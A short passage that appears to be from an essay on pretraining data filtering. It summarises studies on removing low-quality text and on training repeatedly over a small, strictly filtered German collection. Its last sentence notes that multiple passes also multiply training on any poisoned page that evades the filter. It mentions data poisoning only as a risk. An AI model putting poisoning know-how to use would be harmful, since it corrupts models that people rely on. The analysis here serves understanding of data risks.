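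There is good evidence that filtering improves a model's general ability. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and warns that small high-quality collections lack diversity. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) makes a stronger case for strict filtering. German models trained several times on a small, strictly filtered collection consistently did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one, and they were still improving after seven passes. However, standard tests of ability may not reveal what a model has lost on rare topics or dialects. A model that makes seven passes also trains seven times on any poisoned page that gets through the filter.
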